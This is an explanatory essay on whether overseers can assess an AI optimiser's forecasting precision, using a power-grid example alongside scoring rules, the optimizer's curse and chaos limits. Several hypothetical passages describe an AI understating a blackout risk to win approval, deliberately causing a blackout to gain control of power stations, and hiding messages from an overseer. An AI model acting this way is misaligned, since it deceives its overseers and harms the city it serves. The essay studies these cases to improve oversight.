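# Can an AI system's uncertainty about outcomes be known from the outside?

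## What is forecasting precision, and which parts of it can an outsider see?

Some AI systems, called optimisers, predict where each available action would lead and pick the one whose predicted result they rate highest. If the predictions are poor, the choice will usually be poor too, however careful the comparison, so whoever has to approve the choice needs some idea of how good the predictions are. Forecasting precision is how closely a system's forecasts match what then happens. Many of the tools for measuring it come from meteorology. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) recounts how Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a way to grade probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

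Suppose an AI system manages a city's electricity on an evening when a large crowd fills the centre. It proposes a plan to change which lines and substations carry the load, which would save €2 million. It also reports a 1% chance that the plan will cause a blackout, which would cost €100 million. An official must approve or reject the plan. At 1% the plan looks worthwhile, because on average it saves money as long as the chance of a blackout is below 2%. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on an estimate that the official did not produce and has no obvious way to check.

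### Three things that can come apart

The system's stated confidence, operative confidence and actual accuracy can each differ from the others. Its stated confidence is the probability it gives when asked, here the 1% on the official's screen. Its operative confidence is the probability that would explain its behavior, regardless of its stated confidence. Its actual accuracy is how well its forecasts match what happens on the grid.

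In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), language models' stated confidence did not match their operative confidence, the level their choices implied. The models took exam questions and could decline to answer. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, a penalty given in the prompt and set as high as 100. Answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above λ/(1+λ), which is about 91% when the penalty is 10 and about 99% when it is 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51% with penalties of 10 or more, but its decision to answer or decline was the best one given its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Across the models, declining stayed rare even at the highest penalties, so anyone who saw only the choices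 would have inferred that the models were nearly certain.

Wang and colleagues allow that the models may hold some internal probability that fits their choices better than the probability the models report, but they lean towards the explanation that the models habitually answer whatever the stakes. If so, no probability explains the behaviour very well, and operative confidence is a poor description of those models on that task, because the idea applies only when choices respond to stakes.

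Stated probabilities seem to be a better guide to what a model believes when the model is more capable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models sixteen differently framed questions about each of several hundred cases, ranging from screening patients for kidney disease to finding the werewolf in a party game. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief the researchers inferred from all the other answers together. It was a much worse guide for weak models. The study used one-off questions in a prompt, which is quite different from running a grid.

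The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is more familiar. In the same exam experiment, GPT-4.1-mini got nearly every answer wrong but reported 91% confidence on average. Its calibration error, the typical distance between its stated confidence and the share of answers it got right, was 84 percentage points.

That leaves operative confidence and accuracy. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker can hold badly mistaken beliefs in good faith. Suppose the grid system learned from five years of load records that contain no crowd of this size. It reports a 1% risk of a blackout and keeps exactly as much reserve power ready as that risk justifies, but blackouts follow 5% of such plans. The official would find no discrepancy between the system's reports and its plans, however long they compared them.

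### Calibration and resolution

Accuracy has two parts, calibration and resolution, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. Resolution is how well forecasts distinguish cases where an event happens from cases where it doesn't.

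Suppose some part of the city's network overloads on 100 of 1,000 evenings. Anna forecasts a 10% chance of an overload every evening. Ben forecasts 2% on 800 of the evenings, 16 of which have overloads, and 42% on the other 200, 84 of which do. Both are calibrated, because overloads happen at exactly the rates they forecast. Anna could have made all her forecasts in advance, since they require no knowledge of any particular evening.

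Anna's and Ben's forecasts differ in their Brier scores. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an overload coded 1 and a quiet evening 0, so lower is better. Anna's score is 0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.090, and Ben's is 0.0644.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 where such a difference comes from. Group the evenings by the probability the forecaster stated, and the Brier score splits exactly into

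Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the frequency observed in it, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. Both averages count every evening equally. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency, which here gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Ben's resolution is 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.42 − 0.10)² = 0.0256, which accounts for all of his lead over Anna. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the same split to other scores of this family and to events with more than two outcomes.

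Another forecaster, Clara, sorts the evenings exactly as Ben does but exaggerates the probabilities, saying 1% where he says 2% and 70% where he says 42%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (always 10%) | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Ben (2% or 42%) | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 0.0644 |
| Clara (1% or 70%) | 0.0158 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 0.0802 |

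Clara is badly calibrated but still beats Anna, and an outsider with her record can correct her forecasts. If the outsider reads each 70% as 42% and each 1% as 2%, her forecasts match Ben's. Relabelling would not help Anna, because her forecasts never vary. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes the extreme case of a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that does not. This forecaster has perfect resolution and a reliability term of 1, the worst possible, but anyone who reversed the forecasts would never be wrong.

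Resolution matters to the official because a calibrated 1% comes true 1% of the time only on average, across all the evenings to which the system gives that figure. Suppose that plans of this kind cause a blackout on 0.2% of ordinary evenings and on 8.2% of evenings with a big crowd, and that one evening in ten has a big crowd. A system that gives every plan a 1% chance of causing a blackout is then perfectly calibrated, but tonight, with the crowd in the streets, its figure is too low by a factor of about eight.

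### Why scoring rules reward honest reports

A forecaster that knows how it will be graded may report a probability it doesn't believe in order to get a better score. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster that believes the probability is 10% and states p expects a penalty of 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p, or 0.1 + 0.8p, which is lowest when it states zero.

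Squaring the distance removes the incentive. If the forecaster believes q and states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecast does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so a forecaster expects its best score by reporting what it believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. Using natural logarithms, Anna averages 0.325 and Ben 0.214.

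The Brier and logarithmic rules treat rare disasters such as blackouts differently. If a system estimates a 5% chance of a blackout but reports 1%, its expected Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.0491, about 3%, while its expected logarithmic score rises about 21%. Reporting 0% for a blackout that then happens gives a penalty of 1 under the Brier rule and infinity under the logarithmic one. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters in different orders even with unlimited data, so whoever picks the rule also decides which mistakes count most.

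All of this assumes a forecaster that wants a good score and has nothing else to gain. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) states this condition precisely, saying that honest reporting is the best strategy for a forecaster whose utility rises linearly with the score. A system built to cut electricity costs may not meet that condition. If a low blackout figure gets its plan approved, the €2 million could easily outweigh a Brier score that is 3% worse. Language models pose a more basic problem. Yamin and colleagues observe that it is hard to justify any particular assumption about what a model values and hard to offer it a credible reward. We therefore cannot rely on a proper scoring rule to make an AI system candid, but we can still use one to grade whatever the system reported once the outcomes are known.

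### Irreducible uncertainty and ignorance

Ben's score of 0.0644 doesn't show how much better anyone could have done. Neither does the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula, which depends only on how often overloads happen. That term is 0.09, and Ben has already explained 0.0256 of it. Some of what remains may be irreducible uncertainty, which no available information or computation could remove. The rest is ignorance, and somebody with better sensors or a better model could get a better score than Ben.

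*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates irreducible uncertainty with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecaster says 70% before every toss, which gives a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 and a logarithmic score of 0.61. Both scores stay above zero even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

The coin toss is irreducibly uncertain only by assumption, though. Someone who knew a real coin's speed and spin could predict the toss better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about dice, which are random only relative to a model too coarse to track their tumbling. It contrasts them with radioactive decay, where, on the standard view, physical law rules out a better forecast. Crowds and power grids look more like dice. Much of their apparent randomness comes from details that nobody has measured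 or that nobody could process before the decision is due.

This is why the definition needs the word "available", and why there is more than one kind of ignorance. A protective relay on the grid might trip only above a load the city has never reached. Whether the relay works is a fact, but ten more years of ordinary evenings would not reveal it, while a single load test would. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) builds a mathematical example with this structure and concludes that it makes no sense to call an uncertainty reducible without saying what data one could collect. Researchers use the term "irreducible" inconsistently. *Position* (2025), on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that counts as irreducible whatever a given class of models cannot capture, and another that objects that a better class of models might capture it. The official should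 side with the second school, because a weak forecasting model does not make the grid any more random.

### What an outsider can get hold of

An outsider may have four kinds of evidence about the system. None of them covers everything, and most are of little use alone.

| Evidence | Bears on | What else the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Stated confidence | Nothing |
| Actions | Operative confidence | An idea of what the system is trying to achieve |
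| Internal states | Operative confidence, possibly | Outside labels that give the signals a meaning |
| Outcomes | Actual accuracy | The forecasts that went with them, over many cases |

Reports are the easiest to get, and the official already has one. Actions are harder to interpret. If the system buys a backup generator, that may be because it assigns a high probability to a blackout or because it gives great weight to avoiding one, and an observer can't tell which from the purchase alone.

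An outsider can learn more by combining the kinds of evidence. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnostic decision, then compared both with the patient's true state. In all sixteen pairings of model and medical dataset, the decision contained information about the patient that the stated probability did not, though for the strongest models the amount was small. The test doesn't require any assumption about what the model values. Even if the decisions had added no information, that would not have proved the stated probabilities sincere, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport on purpose and still pass the test.

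Internal states are the numbers a network computes as it runs, including the probability it assigns to each possible next word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters which found that confidence estimates derived from these word probabilities are more reliable and less prone to overconfidence than the confidence a model states in words. Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as truth or falsehood from the network's activity. Because probes learn from examples that people have labelled, it is unclear how much of a probe's output comes from the labels and how much from anything the system itself relies on.

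Only outcomes are direct evidence of accuracy, and an outsider can use them without the system's cooperation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes separate models that learn from past results to predict where a system will fail, without using the system's own confidence. But outcomes come after the decision, and a single outcome is weak evidence. A night without a blackout has a 99% chance if the true risk is 1% and a 95% chance if it is 5%, so seeing one barely helps to tell the two risks apart.

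## Why does judging an action depend on how well the system foresaw its results?

An error in the system's 1% blackout estimate could reverse the official's decision on the grid plan. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the system chose this plan for how good it looked.

### The break-even point

If p is the chance that the plan causes a blackout, then on average the plan is worth

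value = €2 million − p × €100 million

The plan's expected value is +€1 million if the probability is 1% and zero if it is 2%. If events to which the system assigns a 1% probability actually happen between 0.5% and 5% of the time, the plan's expected value could be anywhere from +€1.5 million to −€3 million, and the official can't tell from the report where in that range it falls.

An official who cares only about average cost can use the average frequency over the plausible range instead of the exact frequency. If every value between 0.5% and 5% is equally likely, the average is 2.75% and the plan loses €750,000. If each doubling is equally likely, so that the true figure is as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 2% and 4%, the average is about 1.95% and the plan gains roughly €50,000. Both results are far below the €1 million gain expected at a risk of 1%. An estimate of 1% can overstate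 the true risk by at most one percentage point but can understate it by much more, so doubt about a small probability usually counts against the plan. An official who can't assign probabilities within the range needs another decision rule.

We can also put a price on knowing the precision. If the true frequency is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, and the official can't tell which, the official should reject the plan and gain nothing. An official who could find out would approve the plan in the good case and gain €1.5 million, so finding out is worth €750,000 on average.

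Poor resolution also costs money. In the earlier example, the risk was 0.2% on ordinary evenings and 8.2% on crowded ones. If the system estimates a 1% risk every evening and the official approves every plan, the average gain is €1 million an evening. If the system could tell the crowded evenings apart, the official would turn down the plan on those evenings, when it loses an average of €6.2 million, and the average gain would rise to €1.62 million.

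Precision doesn't matter much when the break-even point is far from any plausible risk. A plan that saved €20 million would break even at a 20% risk, so the official could approve it whether the true risk was 0.5% or 5%. Precision matters most for actions with a modest, likely benefit and a small chance of a very large loss.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The official sees one plan, which the system may have picked after comparing hundreds. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision maker takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, that option turns out worse on average than its estimate. This happens even if each estimate, taken alone, is as likely to be too high as too low, because the highest estimate is usually the highest partly due to an error in its favour.

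The effect grows with the number of options and the noise in the estimates. Suppose several plans have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the best-looking plan is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise when there are three plans, about 1.5 when there are 10, and about 2.5 when there are 100.

Small errors in the individual estimates could therefore produce the whole result the official sees. Suppose the system compared 100 plans, each of which saves €2 million but carries a true blackout risk of 2%, so that its net value is zero. If the risk estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, the lowest of the 100 will be about 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 percentage point below the truth. The system will then report a plan with a 1% risk and an apparent value of €1 million.

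Real differences between the plans reduce the effect, though by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. After correcting an error in their simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of noise apart. The decision maker still picks the best option 73% of the time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the decision need not be bad, but the estimate of its results is too optimistic. That optimism still matters when an official must compare the plan with doing nothing.

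Approving only plans that look profitable has the same effect, even if the system proposes a single plan. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through an example with language models that propose improvements and keep those that test well. In the equivalent case for the grid, a plan would lose €1 million, and the estimate of its profit has a standard deviation of €1 million. The plan looks profitable only 16% of the time, but when it does, the estimate is too high by €1.53 million on average.

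The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the true values of plans vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the estimates add noise with standard deviation σ, then

adjusted value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (claimed value − m)

Suppose m = 0 and τ = 3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is 9/10 and a claimed value of 10 is worth 9. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6, the fraction is 9/45 and the same claim is worth 2. A claim of 5 from the precise source is worth 4.5, so the official should prefer it to the claim of 10 from the noisy one.

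The fraction also gives the size of the curse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, it is h², the share of the variation in measured values that reflects real differences. The candidate with the highest measured value out of K is overrated on average by (1 − h²) × s × κ, where s is the standard deviation of the measured values and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Here are the results for ten plans with the numbers above.

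| Standard deviation of the noise | Average claim for the best-looking plan | Average true value of that plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 2.1 |

The less precise system predicts twice as much benefit as the other system, but the plan it picks is worth half as much as the other's. An official who compared the two systems by predicted benefit would choose the wrong one.

Smith and Winkler describe the adjustment as "disciplined skepticism", but it requires a value for σ, the precision that the official doesn't know. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, recommends the method and quotes their warning that it requires knowing how uncertain both the estimates and the true values are. A reader of the post objected that the corrected figures still rest on guesses about both. I think this is true for the official, although the spread of the system's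 estimates offers a clue. If the official knows that the plans' true values have a standard deviation of about 3, and the system's estimates have a standard deviation of 6.7, then independent noise of about 6 would explain the excess.

The official also needs to know whether the system has already corrected its estimate. If it has shrunk a raw estimate of 10 to 2 and the official multiplies by 9/45 again, the plan will seem to be worth 0.4 instead of 2.

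A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the action it recommends. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with an accurate, calibrated model, historical data from randomly assigned treatments, and separate samples for choosing a treatment and for evaluating it. The true outcome is best at an intermediate treatment level and zero at the maximum, but the model recommends the maximum. If the best level is 90% of the maximum, the model predicts 95% of the best achievable outcome rather than zero. The model fits the data well overall but fails at the treatment level the optimisation selects, where the data provide little information.

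*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models. A common technique generates N answers and keeps the one a learned scoring model rates highest. If the scores are accurate only for typical answers, this can favour an answer the scoring model misjudges. The paper subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the score, which again requires some measure of where the scores are unreliable. The precision that matters to the grid official is therefore the system's precision on plans it would pick, which may be much worse than its precision on plans engineers have used before.

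### Accident or intention

Suppose the official approves the plan and a blackout follows. The city responds by giving the system control of three backup power stations, which serves its objective by letting it cut costs further. Did the system choose the plan to bring this about, or was the blackout an accident?

Let π be the probability, before the event, that the system was aiming at a blackout, r the chance that a blackout follows if it was, and a the chance that one follows if it wasn't. Bayes' rule gives

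probability that it was intended = πr / [πr + (1 − π)a]

If π and a are both 1% and the system could bring about a blackout with 90% reliability, the result is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%, which gives the official serious grounds for suspicion. If the system could do so with only 5% reliability, the result is about 5%, and the same blackout gives the official very weak grounds.

A second blackout under the same conditions changes how we judge the system's action, as long as the system had the same aim both times and the two events are otherwise independent.

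| Reliability if intended | Probability of intention after one blackout | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 17% | 80% |
| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 90% | 48% | 99% |

After two blackouts it hardly matters whether the reliability was 50% or 90%, but an investigator still has to rule out 5%.

The accident rate, a, matters as much as the reliability, and an investigator who takes it from the system's own forecast can be misled. If the system reports a = 1% but blackouts really follow 5% of such plans by accident, the investigator would calculate a 48% probability of intention with 90% reliability, when the correct figure is 15%. An honest system with poor forecasts would look much guiltier than it was, because its own report made the accident seem improbable.

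A system that aims to cause a blackout can do so reliably only if it can predict which plan will cause one. In a blog post since replaced by a later essay, Nottingham argues further that anyone who models an event well enough to predict it confidently should also understand how to change it. A reader replied that he could confidently predict tomorrow's sunrise but couldn't stop it. He is right that prediction doesn't provide control, but the grid system already controls the switches, so what it still needs to cause a blackout is mostly foresight.

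Some steering needs very little foresight. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C by reacting to each change in temperature, without forecasting anything. A system that could try something, watch the grid and try again might reach its target reliably despite poor forecasts. Imprecise forecasts are therefore better evidence of an accident when the system acted only once and couldn't adjust.

A blackout can also fall between accident and intention. The system may have predicted a 5% chance of a blackout, reported 1%, and gone ahead because the savings outweighed the risk by its own standards. It knowingly accepted more risk than it disclosed, though it didn't aim to cause a blackout. To distinguish this from an honest underestimate, the investigator needs to know what the system foresaw. A single blackout reveals little about that, because the system's choice depended on both its beliefs and its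 goals.

### What the system may know and the overseer may not

So far the official and the system have disagreed only about a number. The system may also have noticed something the official has never considered.

Suppose ten plans look identical to the official. One has a 20% risk of causing a blackout because it sends power through a substation with a faulty relay, and the other nine are safe. A system that can't detect the fault picks the bad plan one time in ten, so its choice carries an average risk of 2% and is worth nothing on average. A system that detects the fault and counts the full cost of a blackout always avoids the bad plan, so its choice is worth €2 million. A system that detects the fault and gains from a blackout always picks the bad plan, at an average loss of €18 million. Better foresight therefore raises the best result the official can expect and lowers the worst, and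 its value depends on what the system is trying to achieve.

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the general difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer wants to reward a system for good actions, but the system may have information about an action that the overseer lacks. *Informed oversight*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment, states the requirement more formally. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y and B(y) the overseer's estimate of it, which the system receives as its reward. If the system can't predict where B will be wrong, then as far as it can tell, maximising B is the same as maximising U. Arbital calls such an estimate "efficient" relative to the system.

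The overseer can fail this requirement even if it is more intelligent than the system. In one of Arbital's examples, the system solves a Sudoku and hands over part of its solution. The overseer can find a solution itself, but most solutions won't match that part, so it may be unable to tell whether the part is right. In another example, the system produces pictures of cats, some of which contain hidden messages. The overseer can't detect the messages, so it has to give every picture the same score.

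Efficiency is a comparison between two forecasters, so the official has to know something about both to judge it. If an official scores all ten plans equally, those scores are efficient relative to a system that can't detect the fault, but dangerously inefficient relative to one that can. The official knows the same things in both cases, and only the system's precision differs.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later tried to define an overseer better informed than the system it oversees. Roughly, the overseer's beliefs dominate the system's, from a given person's point of view, if that person would adopt the overseer's expectation about any quantity even after learning what the system expects. The definition depends on that person's trust and requires no measurement of accuracy. Christiano acknowledges that this is weaker than knowing the system won't trick the overseer,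 but thinks it is enough to remove the reason for expecting trouble. His discussion of opaque programs shows that such trust might still come from a track record. If a search selects a program because it predicted past data well, we have some reason to believe its next prediction, even if we don't understand how it works.

A related idea applies when a system is much better than the observer at some task. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict its moves exactly, except in games simple enough for perfect play, but can predict that it will win. Arbital's term for this combination is Vingean uncertainty.

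If a second program picked each chess move at random, using exactly the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves, you would have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you would expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. You would expect different results only because you know how strong Deep Blue is, and you know that because it has played many games under fixed rules with a clear winner.

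The grid official may not know how accurate the system's estimates are. Suppose the system proposes cutting power to a district where nothing seems wrong. It estimates that this gains €1 million, while the official estimates that it loses €1 million. If their errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by one over the square of its error's standard deviation. Suppose the official's error has a standard deviation of €2 million. If the system's is €1 million, the combined estimate is a gain of €600,000. If the system's is €4 million, the combined estimate is a loss of €600,000. The proposal probably reflects something the official missed in the first case and a mistake in the second, but the official can't tell which from the proposal alone.

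Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes the assumption that would settle such disagreements in the system's favour. An agent is efficient relative to you if you can't systematically predict its errors or think of a better strategy for its goals. An odd move by such an agent is a sign that it has seen something you missed. According to the article, no agent known at the time was efficient relative to all of humanity, except in very limited domains. A chess program can be efficient relative to an ordinary player, but it would be a mistake to assume that a grid system is efficient just because it is complicated or usually right.

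Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, distinguishes unpredictability from skill. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if an observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program's play is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice can safely predict that the program won't knock the board over. Greater intelligence is the classic cause, but Yudkowsky notes that a less competent system could also be unpredictable because it searches among options that people find hard to explore. An official therefore can't conclude that a proposed plan is clever just because they have never seen anything like it.

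In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know. Yudkowsky's example is a person from the 11th century who sees a sketch of an air conditioner and can't recognise it as a good way to cool a house. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that we may then be unable to put a low upper limit on what the agent could achieve. This matters for judging intention, because an investigator who puts the system's reliability at 5% is claiming to know such a limit. The claim that a system is strongly uncontainable also needs evidence, since it implies that the system has useful knowledge we lack.

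### Could rules replace forecasts?

An official might avoid having to judge the system's forecasts by checking its plan against rules. For example, grid operators could forbid any plan that loads a line above 90% of its rated capacity or leaves a hospital without backup power. Anyone with the plan and the wiring diagram can check whether the plan follows these rules, however accurate the system's forecasts are.

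The objection fully holds for compliance with rules like these. But engineers chose the 90% limit because they expected lines to fail above it, so the rule depends on how precisely the engineers can forecast, rather than how precisely the system can. Relying on the engineers' forecasts is often a good choice, because they may have decades of tests behind them. It helps less when the system proposes something those tests didn't cover.

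Rules that mention consequences achieve even less. To apply "Do not create an unreasonable risk of a blackout", the official needs the 1% again. The rule against hidden messages in Arbital's cat pictures has a different weakness, because the overseer can't tell from the picture whether the system has broken it. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a way to deter forbidden actions that are hard to recognise. The proposal assumes that the overseer can describe a set of advice in which at least one item would expose the concealment. It also makes an assumption about the system's foresight, namely that the system correctly models how its reward will work.

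Rules also leave the system to choose among the actions they permit. If all ten plans in the relay example comply, the official still faces an average risk of 0%, 2% or 20%, depending on the system's goals and what it can foresee. A stricter rule could ban any route through an untested substation, though it would also rule out some good plans. Such rules limit the system to actions whose worst results are tolerable, so the official needs less precision. They work best where people know the possible failures well enough to list them.

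### Could results replace forecasts?

Another way to avoid the question is to ignore what the system foresaw and judge it only by the results. This works well for low-stakes decisions that come up often. If a system adjusts the brightness of street lamps every night, the city can add up the savings and complaints over a few months and decide whether to keep it. The city doesn't need to see the system's forecasts, because the totals already include the effects of the bad ones.

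A single result is too little evidence to judge the grid plan by. If the true risk of a blackout is 5%, an official who judged by the result would praise a bad decision 19 times out of 20. A hundred such plans would distinguish a 5% risk from a 0.5% risk fairly well, since the chance of no blackouts is 61% if the true risk is 0.5% and only 0.6% if it is 5%. But if the risk is 5%, the city should expect five blackouts and a net loss of €300 million over those hundred plans.

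Results also arrive too late to inform the approval, unless the official can first try the plan somewhere a failure would do little damage. And they can't establish whether the system intended the blackout, because an investigator who knows every detail of it still needs to know whether the system could have caused it with 5% or 90% reliability.

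## Do the limits of predictability tell us how much a system could know?

An official who can't wait for results could consider how predictable the event is. Nobody can predict a fair lottery, so the official doesn't need to check a system's record to reject a claim that it can predict next week's numbers. If physics limited forecasts of crowds or blackouts in a similar way, the official could put an upper bound on the precision of a system's forecasts without knowing anything about the system.

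Chaotic processes come closest to having such a limit, because a small error in what we know about their present state grows exponentially as we predict further ahead.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how far ahead anyone could predict a pinball's path. He simplified the pinball machine to three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

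Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces slightly different directions. For a nearly head-on hit, the directions differ by an angle of d/R. A bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2d/R to each other. When they reach the next disk, they are at least

(2L/R) × d = 5d

apart. A glancing hit separates them even more.

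The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is larger than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the disk might miss it.

Better measurement helps surprisingly little, because each extra bounce requires five times the precision.

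| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 21.9 |

The last row matters because Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out measurements finer than an atom's width, which is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball, the principle alone would allow an error as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although heat and imperfections in the disks would limit precision long before that. But even if Heninger's starting error is ten million times too large, correcting it adds only ten bounces, so mistakes about the best possible measurement have little effect on ceilings of this kind.

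Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. They imagine a system with unlimited computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics. It could solve the equations for the pinball perfectly, but it would have to start from a measurement with some error, so its predictions would fail soon after ours. More thinking wouldn't help, because the system lacks information about the ball's starting position.

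AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses "headroom" to mean the gap between human ability and the best possible ability. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because almost anyone can learn to force a draw. Chess has plenty, as computers have shown by beating the best humans since 1997. Predicting a pinball's path has little, because even the best possible predictor would do it poorly.

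The argument covers only some predictions. Heninger and Johnson point out that we can often predict the statistics of a chaotic process, such as how often the ball hits each disk, even when we can't predict where the ball will go next. A more capable system might predict those statistics better than people do. But in messier processes, the statistics themselves may change unpredictably.

### Playing well without predicting

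Good pinball players get very high scores, so the limit on predicting the ball doesn't stop people from playing well. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the board where it bounces chaotically. He takes this as support for his view, since the players have to work around the chaos. But it also shows that we can't use the 12-bounce limit to work out how many points a player can score. For a capable system, we would want to know the equivalent of that score, which is how well the system can perform.

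A player who could touch the ball could beat the limit even between the disks. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 millimetres and a fast mechanism corrects its path to the same precision after every bounce. The error grows to 0.5 millimetres by the next disk, and the mechanism reduces it to 0.1 again. The ball could stay between the disks for thousands of bounces, and the controller would never need to predict more than one bounce ahead. Engineers use the same approach with the turbulent plasma in fusion experiments, where fast controllers react before a disturbance grows. Some control needs no forecast or measurement. For example, a pendulum will balance upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

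A system can also pick a plan whose result doesn't depend on the thing it can't predict. Suppose a festival is three weeks away, there is a 40% chance of a storm that evening, and nobody can make a more precise forecast that far ahead. One plan relies on cheap wind power and saves €3 million if the evening is calm but loses €5 million in a storm. Another keeps gas plants in reserve and saves €1 million either way. The wind plan loses €200,000 on average, so the system should choose the reserve plan, and it only needs to know roughly how common storms are to do so.

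The robust plan reduces the value of a forecast but doesn't eliminate it. A system that knew whether the storm was coming could use the wind plan on calm evenings and the reserve plan on stormy ones, which would save €2.2 million on average.

I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions rather than disagreeing about chaos. Heninger and Johnson are right that some forecasts are impossible for any system, but a system can often reach its goals without those forecasts, as their critics point out. The limit on prediction matters most when a system acts once, can't adjust, and needs a long chain of events to go a particular way. AI Impacts gives the example of a story in which an AI's remark changes a person's tone of voice, which eventually leads to the construction of deadly nanofactories. No system could plan that chain in advance, but a system that could keep intervening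 wouldn't need to.

### Weather

In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues distinguish a practical limit from an intrinsic one. The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict with today's models and measurements, and the intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could predict if both were nearly perfect. The paper puts the practical limit for day-to-day weather in the mid-latitudes at about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier.

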